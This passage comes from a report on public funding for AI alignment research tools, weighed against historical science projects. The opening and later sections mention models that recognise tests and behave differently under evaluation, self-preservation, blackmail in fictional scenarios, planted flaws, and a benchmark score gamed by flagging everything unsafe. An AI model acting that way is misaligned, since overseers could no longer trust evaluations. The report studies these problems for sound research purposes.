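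Anthropic believes this made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look slightly safer than it was on behaviours such as self-preservation. A model can also look worse than it is if it plays along with an implausible story. In one scenario, a company dumped clean water into the ocean, which the documents described as harmless. Some models still tried to report the company to outsiders, perhaps because the story seemed set up for whistleblowing.

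Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and new measures to make tests harder to recognise. The third version has an add-on that runs a test with the instructions and software the model would have in real use. These changes should help, but newer models may detect clues that older ones did not, so somebody will have to keep improving the tests.

Training a model to do well on a test makes this problem worse, because the model may learn to recognise the test instead of losing the flaw. In their experiment on Claude Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues therefore rejected any method that made the model more aware of being tested.

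Tests also become too easy. Once nearly every model passes, a test can no longer show which is better, as happened in the last years of the ImageNet contest. Chen and colleagues had to select benchmarks separately for different models, because the same tasks are easier for more capable models. Perfect scores on an alignment test are also ambiguous, since the models could have improved or could have learned what is being tested. Publishing a test may shorten the time it stays useful. *AuditBench* openly describes the 14 flaws in its models, so future AI investigators could have seen the answers in training.

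Some tests contain errors from the start. Chen and colleagues checked general abilities with three benchmarks, including MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues estimated that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, and they found errors in 57% of the virology questions they sampled. When researchers compare the same model before and after training, most of these errors affect both scores, so they matter less than when two leading models differ by a point or two.

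Errors in alignment tests are harder to find because an expert can't look up the right answer. Model organisms help too, because a test for a flaw should give different results for models with and without it. When Anthropic had an AI agent build tests for behaviours that researchers specified, 88% of its attempts passed this check. The failures were mostly tests for subtle or rare behaviours, which auditors are also more likely to miss on their own.

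## What separated the successes from the failures

ImageNet changed its field within a few years, while most cancer centres ignored most of caBIG's software. ImageNet had a clear score, but the two projects also differed in cost, management and how much work users had to do to adopt them, so comparing them can't show which difference was the cause. Across all the cases, every simple explanation has at least one exception.

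### The cases side by side

Years in the table are counted from the start of work unless a cell gives another starting point. "One measure" means a single number people could use to judge the project or the methods they tested with it. The entries for theory are rough judgements.

| Case | Cost | Years to first wide use | Maturity of theory | One measure? | Did a prototype have users? | Who set priorities | Who pays for upkeep |
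|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubble and its archive | Billions of dollars | About 8 from launch, for the archive | High for light, low for what is in the sky | No | Yes, earlier telescopes | Astronomers, through proposals | NASA |
| Human Genome Project | $2.7 billion | About 10, for a draft | High | Nearly: cost of accurate sequence | Yes, Sanger sequencing | Funders and heads of centres | NIH, for the databases |
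| $1,000 Genome programme | $220 million | About 4 | High | Yes, cost per genome | Not for most methods | NHGRI set the target, applicants chose methods | Companies that sell the machines |
| ImageNet | Perhaps under $2 million for labels | About 6 | Medium: agreed task, disputed methods | Yes, top-5 error | Yes, smaller datasets | Li's group | University researchers |
| caBIG | At least $350 million | Over 7 for most tools | Mixed: familiar software, vague idea of data sharing | No | Rarely | NCI managers and contractors | NCI, since volunteers never took over |
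| Human Brain Project | €607 million | Unclear; EBRAINS opened after 6 | Low | No | Only for some parts | Three scientists, later a board of 22 | Member fees and short EU grants |
| Focused research organizations | Usually $20–50 million each | Too early for most | Varies | Milestones that teams revise | Yes for Lean | Founders and Convergent | Each must find someone before it closes |
| Open interpretability tools | $9 million for NDIF, others unclear | Under 1 from release, for Gemma Scope | Low | No | Some | Programmers, a university group and AI companies | Companies and grants |
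| Alignment test suites | Unclear | Under 2 from release, for Inspect | Low | For single tests, not for safety | Yes, in-house software | UK AISI and Anthropic | UK government and a nonprofit |

Neither cost nor money for upkeep separates the successes from the failures. Labelling ImageNet probably cost less than 1% of what the Human Brain Project did. NCI supported caBIG's tools for years, but most of them did not become popular.

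### Five explanations and their exceptions

The maturity of a field only partly explains which projects succeeded. It fits genome sequencing and brain modelling, since biologists knew what DNA does before they paid to sequence it, whereas brain modellers did not know which details of a neuron mattered. But caBIG failed even though programmers understood databases and networks well, and X-ray astronomy succeeded even though Giacconi's group had no theory that predicted Scorpius X-1 when they found it.

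But Giacconi's group understood its detector, so it had good reason to trust a surprising signal. Understanding the instrument therefore seems more important than knowing what it will find. Interpretability researchers understand their instruments much less well, since they often can't tell whether a feature belongs to the model or to the sparse autoencoder.

A measurable target helped sequencing and computer vision, but Hubble succeeded without one. No single score could have covered both its planned observations and its unplanned work on dark energy. Some projects had plenty of numbers but learned little from them. The Human Brain Project beat nine of its 15 performance targets, and caBIG's managers could report more than 120 nodes. A measure is more useful if it can show that a tool doesn't work. For example, testing a sequencing machine on a virus of known sequence could reveal the machine's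 errors.

caBIG's reviewers emphasised existing demand, and GenePattern and Lean support them. ImageNet doesn't, because few computer vision researchers wanted a huge dataset until they had one. caBIG itself is also an awkward case, since its largest investment was in clinical software, which the cancer centres had asked for. What people say they need is evidently weaker evidence than what they already use.

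Competition between methods made sense for the $1,000 Genome programme because it was unclear which method would win. The Human Genome Project had less need to pay for alternatives because Sanger sequencing already worked, and the project did well using improved versions of that one method. Competition from Celera did speed it up. Competition can also help researchers while hurting the funder's own project. For example, several cancer centres were better off with commercial software than with caBIG's.

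Bad governance seems to explain only part of why caBIG and the Human Brain Project failed. Three scientists controlled the Human Brain Project and caBIG had no outside scientific board, but Li's small group had at least as much control over ImageNet. Her group could do less harm if it was wrong, because researchers who disliked ImageNet could ignore it. Better governance might have exposed caBIG's faults sooner. The Human Brain Project lacked a theory of which details to simulate, which better governance could not have provided, and the reforms of 2015 did not lead to a simulated brain.

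A combination of explanations fits the table better than any one alone. The clearest successes gave outsiders something they could use, check and reject fairly early, and the tool's makers understood how it worked. But this combination could easily fit by luck. Five yes-or-no explanations allow 32 combinations, and nine cases leave at least 23 of them without an example. Knowing how a project ended also makes it hard to rate its governance or theory fairly.

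### Famous tools and forgotten ones

The choice of cases is a bigger problem. ImageNet is in the table because it became famous, and people rarely write histories of datasets that no one downloaded.

Suppose a government funds 1,000 tools, 700 of which have a clear target, and 5% of tools succeed whether or not they have one. Then 70% of the successes (35 of 50) and 70% of the failures (665 of 950) have a clear target. A historian who studies only the successes will see that most had a target and may wrongly conclude that targets work.

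caBIG and the Human Brain Project correct this only partly, because they are famous too. They failed, or disappointed people, expensively enough to attract reviews and newspaper articles. A small tool is more likely to fail unnoticed. The table therefore compares a cheap success with two very expensive disappointments, which makes small projects look safer than they probably are.

Which cases count as successes also depends on when they are judged. In 2015 the Protein Data Bank would have looked like a poor investment in structure prediction, but by 2021 it looked excellent. The Human Brain Project's brain atlas could yet make its critics seem too harsh, or EBRAINS could close for lack of money.

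Even a successful tool may get credit that belongs to the material people put into it. Heavy use of a library's books doesn't prove that the library made them more useful, because a good library attracts good books. *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants* (Furman and Stern, 2006) measured both effects for shared collections of cells and microbes. It is one of several studies that use a comparison group to get closer to cause and effect.

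### Cells, genes and mice

These studies mostly use a method called difference-in-differences. Researchers find a tool that suddenly became easier to get, measure how much its use grew, and compare that with growth in a similar group whose access stayed the same. If citations to the first group rise from 10 to 18 a year and citations to the second from 10 to 12, the estimated effect is

(18/10) ÷ (12/10) − 1 = 50%

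The estimate is right only if both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

Furman and Stern studied biological resource centres, which store living materials, check their identity and send them to other laboratories. Checking identity matters because biologists had worked for decades with dozens of supposedly different cell lines that were contaminated with HeLa cells. Some collections moved to a large centre only because the scientist in charge had left or the institution had run short of money, so the moves had little to do with how promising the materials were.

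The final version of the study, published in 2011, compares 108 articles about materials that moved with 108 similar articles about materials that didn't. MIT News' *How research goes viral* reports that the move raised citations by 57% to 135%. In the 2006 draft, the articles whose materials later moved were already getting nearly twice as many citations as the others. Someone who looked only at citations after the move would have found at least a threefold gap and credited the centre with all of it.

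The increase was smaller for materials that the centre sold at higher prices, which suggests that access itself mattered, though publicity might explain some of it. The economists roughly calculate that resource centres cut the cost of each citation tenfold, so they suggest that NIH might gain more from expanding the centres than from funding additional research projects. This is close to the argument for funding tools over projects, though citations are a crude measure of progress.

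The study was possible partly because smaller collections had failed to look after their materials. *The challenges faced by living stock collections in the USA* explains that upkeep is difficult because the organisms have to be kept alive and propagated, usually at a university or another research institution. Stern told MIT News that "we don't fund these institutions at all well".

Restricting a tool seems to do a similar amount of harm. Celera sold access to the genes it had sequenced until the public project sequenced them too, which took two years at most. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, identified 1,682 such genes among the 27,882 then known. By 2009, an average of 1.2 publications had linked each of Celera's genes to human traits, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3% of Celera's genes had led to a diagnostic test,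 compared with 5.4% of the others.

Celera's genes might have been less interesting, so Williams checked whether research on a gene increased once Celera's restrictions ended, and whether genes freed sooner did better than those freed later. She concluded that the restrictions had reduced research and product development by about 20% to 30%. The effect lasted for years, although everyone knew the restrictions would end by 2003. Celera may have made the public project finish sooner, so her estimate does not show that the world would have been better off without the company.

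Wider access can also change who does research. DuPont controlled patents on two methods of engineering mice, Cre-lox and Onco, and put strict conditions on academic use. In the late 1990s it agreed with NIH to let academic researchers use the mice without paying for a licence. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) compared 130 articles describing these mice with 2,041 articles about mice that the agreements did not affect.

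Annual citations rose by 30% relative to the comparison group. The increase was 22% in the first few years and 43% after that, so it outlasted any initial rush to try something new. Citations rose by 38% among senior authors who had never cited a particular mouse before and by 13% among those who had, though the smaller rise could have been chance. New users also took the research in new directions. Articles usually attract fewer new keywords as they age, but a chart in the American Economic Association's *Openness agreements led to a burst of novel research* shows new keywords multiplying for the Cre-lox and Onco articles after access improved.

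*Of Mice and Academics* (Aghion, Murray and colleagues, 2016), the published version of the study, found no fall in the number of new engineered mice under free access. This is reassuring about academic toolmakers, who can earn a reputation from a popular mouse, but a company that needs to recover its costs might make fewer new tools if access were free.

### Satellite images and a hacked games controller

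The largest effect involved satellite images of the Earth. NASA launched its first Landsat satellite in 1972, but from 1985 to 1995 a private company ran the programme, charging $4,400 per image and forbidding buyers to share them. When the government took Landsat back, the price fell to $2,500 and scientists could share images for free. The six images needed for a typical study would have cost $26,400 before the change and at most $15,000 afterwards.

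Clouds and technical faults had left some parts of the world with many clear images and others with few. Cheaper images should help most where there are more of them, so Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, divided the Earth into blocks about 115 miles across and compared those with above-median coverage in 1985 with the rest.

They estimate that better access tripled the number of papers about a well-covered block and increased the number of highly cited papers sixfold. These are large multiples of small numbers, because the average block had only 0.15 papers a year. The chance that a block had any paper in a given year rose by about half. The number of Landsat papers also grew faster than the number of other papers in the earth and environmental sciences, so a general boom in the subject is a less likely explanation.

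Much of the growth came from scientists in poorer countries and at lower-ranked universities. Papers by newcomers were 15% more likely than papers by existing users to cover a place that no Landsat study had covered. Nagaraj and colleagues call these diversity results descriptive because they did not use the same comparison between blocks.

Without a comparison group, the figures can overstate the benefit. NASA reports that after Landsat images became completely free in 2008, use of the data rose twentyfold and the number of papers rose fourfold. Computers and internet connections also improved in those years, so some of that growth would presumably have happened anyway.

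Teodoridis examined an even more sudden fall in cost in *Understanding Team Knowledge Production* (2018). When hackers got Microsoft's Kinect, a motion-sensing games controller, to work with other devices, researchers could use it in place of far more expensive equipment. Teams then had less need for a specialist in motion sensing. Specialists from other areas joined in, often through a generalist who could connect the two fields. This change in who works together and what knowledge they combine might lead to new ideas, but it is not itself a measure of discovery.

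### What AlphaFold changed

AlphaFold is a more recent test. In July 2021, it gave biologists free access to hundreds of thousands of predicted protein structures. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that biologists have kept measuring structures by experiment at about the same rate since.

The total can stay the same even if AlphaFold replaces some experiments, because it can also lead to others. A biologist may no longer need to measure a protein whose shape AlphaFold predicts well, and may use the prediction to plan a different experiment, such as measuring the protein while it is attached to a drug.

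AlphaFold had a clearer effect on which proteins scientists study. According to Kellogg Insight, Hill and Stein found that research spread to more proteins, which they call a "floodlight" effect. For example, a group studying zebrafish reproduction had identified an important protein but lacked the expertise to find its structure. With AlphaFold's prediction, the group could test what the protein does. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) tracked 245,396 measured structures and found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold's release.

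Other AI tools may have the opposite effect. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) covers six natural sciences and reports that scientists who use AI publish more and get more attention, while science as a whole covers a narrower range of topics. The difference may be that AlphaFold gave biologists information about neglected proteins, whereas many AI methods work best on subjects with plenty of existing data. If so, a tool can either widen a field or cause lock-in, depending on which topics it makes easier to study.

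Wider access to AlphaFold also seems to have helped people with fewer resources. *AI-qualizing Science* (Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou, 2025) found benefits for researchers at lower-ranked universities. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) found an early increase in structural biologists' work with computer scientists, which shrank from 2022 to 2024. The paper suggests that easier software made the computer scientists less necessary, much as the Kinect reduced the need for motion-sensing specialists.

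The benefit to medicine is less clear. Innovation Growth Lab (2025) studied about 5 million publications, along with other evidence, and found that AlphaFold encouraged exploration but had "moderate and mixed" effects on patents, clinical articles and research on disease. Five years is a short time in which to expect a new drug, however. The study also reports more experimental work on structures connected with AlphaFold. This need not contradict Hill and Stein, who looked at the field's total, because the scientists who took up AlphaFold may already have been unusually active.

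### Bets on tools that nobody has built

These studies are good evidence for opening a useful tool to more people. They are much weaker evidence for building a new one, because the tool in each study already worked. DuPont's mice existed before NIH negotiated access to them, and Landsat had been collecting images for more than twenty years before the price fell.

Opening a tool is worthwhile when the value added by wider access, *gV*, is greater than the cost of providing that access, *A*. *V* is the tool's value with restricted access, and *g* is the proportion by which wider access raises it. Building a tool is worthwhile when its expected value, *qV*, is greater than the cost of building it, *K*, where *q* is the chance that it works and people use it. Suppose a tool is worth $100 million with restricted access. If wider access adds 30%, a funder should be willing to pay up to $30 million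 to provide it. But if the tool does not exist yet, would cost $20 million to build and has a 10% chance of success, its expected value is only $10 million. None of the studies estimates *q*.

They also come mostly from fields in which researchers broadly agree on what counts as a useful result. A mouse geneticist who cites a paper on an earlier mouse has usually used that mouse in an experiment that other geneticists can judge. In a preparadigmatic field, more papers and citations may only mean that a tool has become fashionable. Gemma Scope would have done well in a citation study, even though some papers that used it criticized sparse autoencoders.

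The evidence on major discoveries is also incomplete. The economists counted papers, citations and diagnostic tests, all of which can increase without a discovery as important as that of quasars. Harwit counted major discoveries but had no comparison group.

To estimate the chance that an unbuilt tool will succeed, researchers would have to compare proposals that narrowly won a funding competition with those that narrowly lost, and follow both for a decade or more. The European contest that chose the Human Brain Project had only two winners and four runners-up, so a convincing study would need to combine many such contests.

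## Which alignment tools deserve public money

Nobody has measured how often new research tools succeed, so a funder considering an alignment tool has to judge the proposal on its merits. The earlier cases suggest eight questions to ask, which we can apply to five candidates: remote access to large open models, a public library of model organisms, a maintained evaluation platform, outside researchers' access to companies' unreleased models, and formal verification tools, which check mathematical proofs about software.

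### Eight questions for a funder

| Question | A good answer |
|---|---|
| Which experiment can't researchers run without the tool? | A named experiment and a group waiting to run it |
| Who already uses a prototype? | People outside the team that built it, whom nobody pays to use it |
| How can anyone check its readings? | Against cases whose answers are known independently |
| Will it still be useful if today's leading theory is wrong? | Yes, because people with rival theories want it too |
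| Would companies supply it anyway? | Not soon, or not to outsiders |
| Does it help safety more than general capability? | Evidence of who would use it and for what |
| Who will maintain it? | An organisation with a budget that outlasts the grant |
| What result would end the funding? | One that could easily happen, written down before the first payment |

caBIG would have done badly on the first two questions. But ImageNet would have struggled with the second too, so a poor answer there should make a funder cautious without ruling the tool out.

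Adding up marks can also mislead. If each question carries two marks, a tool that nobody can check could still score 14 out of 16, and the field might trust its wrong readings for years. It is safer to require that any large grant have both a way to check the tool and a specified result that would end the funding.

### Safety or general capability

It is surprisingly hard to tell whether work helps safety in particular. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues examined this problem for safety benchmarks. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score that combined its results on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. Then they compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

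| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that unlock harmful answers | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
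| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks closely followed model capability. A company could raise these scores just by training a larger model, then advertise the increase as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They also warn that researchers have a reason to describe capability work as safety work when they apply for grants.

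A high correlation suggests that companies will improve the property anyway, so public money would add little even when people value the property, as they do truthfulness. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, because one that gave out random scores would also have a low correlation. The size of the differences between models matters too. If every model scores between 50 and 52, a safety method that raises the score to 70 will stand out whatever the correlation.

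Later evidence makes the negative correlations look less certain. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how often models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models, the more capable ones tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44. The correlation weakened to −0.16 when they expanded the group to 40 models, though the uncertainty was too wide to say whether it had really changed. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also describes the evidence that risk rises with capability as preliminary.

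A model can also appear safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm, a test of whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on it, and the one that scored safest was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that may have been bad at the tasks.

These studies cover benchmarks, and Ren and colleagues left out interpretability and planted flaws because those areas had no well-established benchmarks. To assess a tool, a funder has to estimate who will use it. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 safety researchers 10% more productive and 50,000 capability researchers 1% more productive. The capability side gains five times as much work (500 researcher-years a year against 100). But over five years, safety research gains six extra months of progress, while capability research gains about 18 days. A funder who thinks safety research is racing against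 capability research would fund the tool, but one who objects to any acceleration of capability might not.

### One full scoring

A public library of model organisms is a good example to score in full because its strengths and weaknesses are clear. In this hypothetical scoring, two reasonable judges give each answer 0, 1 or 2 marks.

| Question | Supporter | Sceptic | Reason for the marks |
|---|---|---|---|
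| Blocked experiment | 2 | 2 | Auditors need models whose flaws they don't know in advance |
| Prototype | 2 | 1 | *AuditBench* has 56 models, but it is unclear how many outsiders will use them |
| Ground truth | 2 | 1 | The makers know the planted flaw, but perhaps not every other flaw |
| Useful if theory is wrong | 2 | 0 | Any auditing method can use the library, but natural flaws may be quite different |
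| Companies won't supply it | 1 | 0 | Anthropic already makes model organisms |
| Helps safety more | 2 | 1 | Its main use is auditing, but it also shows how to hide a flaw |
| Maintenance | 1 | 0 | Published flaws go stale, and no permanent owner is in place |
| Result that ends funding | 2 | 2 | Success on planted flaws fails to predict success on natural ones |
| Total out of 16 | 14 | 7 | |

The judges disagree most about whether the library would still be useful if the theory changed. They could partly settle this by testing whether auditing tools rank in the same order on planted flaws as on natural ones. If the order is the same, the sceptical judge should raise several of their scores.

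The comparison would need many tools, because a correlation across only a few can arise by chance. When Wang and colleagues had tested only seven models, two safety benchmarks seemed to rank them in roughly opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

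### The other four candidates

Remote access to large open models does well on most of the questions. Researchers with rival theories can all use it, and a working service, NDIF, already exists. Its operators can check it by running a small model both remotely and on an ordinary computer and comparing the activations. Keeping the largest Llama 3.1 model loaded all year would cost about $290,000, or $5,800 each for 50 groups, assuming eleven processors at $3 an hour each. The main doubt is whether shared access is better than giving researchers money to rent their own processors. A funder could offer both and stop paying for the shared service if researchers prefer to rent.

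Access to unreleased models would allow experiments that work on open models can't replace, such as repeating Anthropic's J-lens experiments on Claude. It could also let outsiders look for flaws in a model before its release. Permission is a bigger obstacle than money. UK AISI's staff have priority access to top models, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, but most academics don't. Public money could pay for secure computers, vetted researchers and lawyers to negotiate access. The money would be wasted if companies allowed only chat access or could veto unfavourable results.

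The British government already funds Inspect, a useful evaluation platform. Another platform would mostly duplicate it, so extra money would do more good paying people to check and improve the tests that run on Inspect. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and classed 170 as tests of known risks with predefined triggers, but only two as tests for entirely unforeseen risks. It also found that 79% of the benchmarks relied mainly or only on pass rates, which ignore how serious a failure is and how often the tested situation arises.

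Yu and colleagues suggest weighting a model's failures by how common each type of request is:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. In a collection of real chats, self-harm made up 0.05% of requests and sexual content 5.93%. The paper's formula multiplies each topic's share of requests by the fraction the model didn't refuse in testing. This gives about one unrefused request in 90,000 for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content, a difference of about 800 times. The paper's table gives a smaller figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula. Self-harm could still deserve more attention, because a single failure may do much more damage.

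Formal verification has the best ground truth of the five because a computer can check the proofs. UK AISI quotes an adviser to its grant programme who favours provable guarantees where a solution must withstand optimization pressure, such as an AI system searching for a way around it. But most alignment goals are still defined too vaguely for proofs, and companies have their own reasons to pay for Lean. Public money makes more sense for a narrow task, such as proving that the software isolating an AI system during a test blocks certain kinds of message.

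### What AI-written software makes cheaper

Several of these tools are mostly software, which is becoming much cheaper to write. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. A typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code, not their quality.

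*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, his program for running JavaScript, into Rust. Translating the 535,496 lines took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude running at the busiest times, and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's customer prices. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed a year. If each cost $250,000, the translation was about 4.5 times cheaper and 33 times faster.

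Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he made the estimate of human time himself. But the new version is in use. Willison (2026), a programmer, found it in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

The translation was an unusually good task for AI because Claude had a working program to copy, and Bun's test suite could check both versions with more than a million checks. The rewrite still introduced 19 known faults, which Sumner's team has since fixed. Someone building a new interpretability tool has no finished version to copy and may have no test that shows whether the tool's explanations are right.

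Cheaper software therefore lowers only part of a tool's cost. Suppose a tool costs $20 million, including $8 million for software, and would be worth $100 million if it succeeded. It needs at least a 20% chance of success to be worth building. If the software cost a fifth as much, the total would fall to $13.6 million and the required chance to 13.6%. This would justify building a few more risky tools, but most of the cost would remain.

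It may also weaken the case for shared software, because a laboratory that can get its own evaluation program written in a day has less reason to wait for a national one. But if every laboratory does this, their results will be harder to compare. That makes common formats and test cases more valuable, and standards were also the part of caBIG that lasted.

### What is still scarce

Computing power is still scarce for some experiments but not for all. Anthropic describes a project in which AI agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent a week on the problem and closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full ability. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing, which many university groups could afford. But the method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale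 models, and testing at that scale costs far more.

Access to a company's private parameters is harder to buy, because coding agents can't produce it. Some data are scarce for a similar reason. Researchers can plant more flaws fairly cheaply, but they need companies' records to learn which flaws arose naturally and how staff discovered them.

Trusted measurement may be the tightest limit, because faster research makes a faulty score more harmful. A benchmark called R-Judge asks models whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe, and 52.7% of its records are. Its main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

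F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that this score was higher than those of five of 21 real models, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. An automated researcher told to raise those models' F1 could succeed by making them call everything unsafe. Such a model would score only 0.5 on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of safe records and the share of unsafe records that a model gets right.

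People also have to decide which results to believe. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. Alignment research may hit this bottleneck sooner, because judging whether an experiment really measured honesty is harder than checking whether a program runs.

### Public money so far

The UK-led Alignment Project, the main public programme aimed specifically at alignment, started in July 2025 with over £15 million. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, new partners have since raised the total to £27 million (roughly $35 million), including £5.6 million from OpenAI. By comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. Open Philanthropy is the largest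 charitable funder in the area and also Transformer's main funder.

The programme chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications across 42 countries, at an average of about £450,000 each. In *Our priority research areas*, UK AISI asks for ways to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions, or to design systems that don't attempt them. The three projects it describes in detail aim to develop new ideas. In one, economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could help control advanced AI systems. Funding new ideas is reasonable in a field short of them, but it leaves a gap in funding for shared tools.

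The programme's terms would also make it hard to build large infrastructure. Its grants run from £50,000 to £1 million, while NDIF needed $9 million. UK AISI pays monthly in arrears against milestone reports, with advances only in exceptional circumstances. That protects public money, but a small nonprofit might struggle to buy processors before it gets paid. When UK AISI announced the grants, it said that applications for the next round would open in the summer, but it now says that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. It does expect to offer other academic grants.

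Companies that build AI, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, are among the programme's funders. Their money is welcome, but a fund that pays for audits of unreleased models should not let those companies help choose the auditors.

American plans involve more money, but less of it is clearly for alignment. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and robustness, but gave no budget. NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs programme suits toolmakers better. Alignment is not among its announced topics, though a team might fit an interpretability tool under the topics of scientific instruments or AI for physical systems.

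### A hypothetical $100 million in three stages

The budget below is hypothetical. It allots 15% of the money to the first year, and the rest goes only to work that passes a review.

| Item | Year 1 | Years 2–3 | Years 4–6 | What would stop the next payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to unreleased models | $3m | $10m | $12m | No company lets outsiders examine a model's internals and publish what they find |
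| Model organisms and records of natural flaws | $4m | $10m | $11m | Tools that find planted flaws do no better on natural ones |
| Remote access to large open models | $3m | $8m | $9m | Researchers prefer to rent their own processors |
| Checking and repairing safety tests | $2m | $5m | $5m | Developers ignore the corrections |
| Formal verification | $1m | $2m | None | No team proves a useful property of software that AI developers run |
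| Open call for other tools | $1m | $3m | $6m | No outsider uses a prototype |
| Independent tracking of results | $1m | $2m | $2m | Continues throughout |
| Total | $15m | $40m | $45m | |

If every item except tracking had an even chance of passing each review, the expected spending in millions of dollars would be

14 + (0.5 × 38) + (0.25 × 43) + 5 = 48.75

The other $51 million or so could go to the items that did best, or to ordinary research grants. Someone who agrees with Steiner that researchers give better value than facilities might reserve half the budget for researchers from the start.

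Good engineers may leave if staged funding makes them unsure whether their jobs will exist next year. Focused research organizations also found it hard to raise money halfway through a project. The funder should therefore set aside the full $100 million at the beginning, write the tests for each review before the work starts, and decide quickly. It should also use reviewers who didn't choose the projects, because people who have spent $15 million on a project will be reluctant to call it a failure.

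The tracking money would pay someone to count outside users and check what happens to proposals that narrowly missed funding. If other funders soon pay for the rejected tools, public money is probably making less difference than it seems.

### Whether the tools would arrive in time

A six-year budget may be too slow for AI. Anthropic says the length of task AI systems can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. Two years at that rate is six doublings, so by the time a tool that took two years to build was ready, models could handle tasks 64 times as long. The weaknesses it was designed for might no longer matter.

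The delay also shortens the time a tool can be useful before important decisions. If a company will decide in three years whether to trust a much more powerful system, a tool that takes two and a half years to become useful can inform only the last six months of research. If improving an existing tool takes six months, researchers can use the improved version for the remaining two and a half years. This favours extending NDIF or *AuditBench* over building a new instrument, even if the new one would eventually be better.

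Ordinary research grants face the same objection, since a new researcher may need years of training and a new idea still has to be tested. Transformer reports that Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, already thinks alignment research is moving too slowly. AI-written software should shorten the delay for some tools, but it will do little to speed up negotiations over access.

If AI systems take over much of alignment research, good tests could become more valuable and bad tests would do more harm, because thousands of automated experiments would depend on them. Checking existing tests is therefore urgent on almost any timetable, and reviewers can start without building anything.

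The $45 million for years four to six is the part of the budget most likely to arrive too late. A funder who expects the critical decisions within three years could spend that money earlier, on whatever passes the first review.
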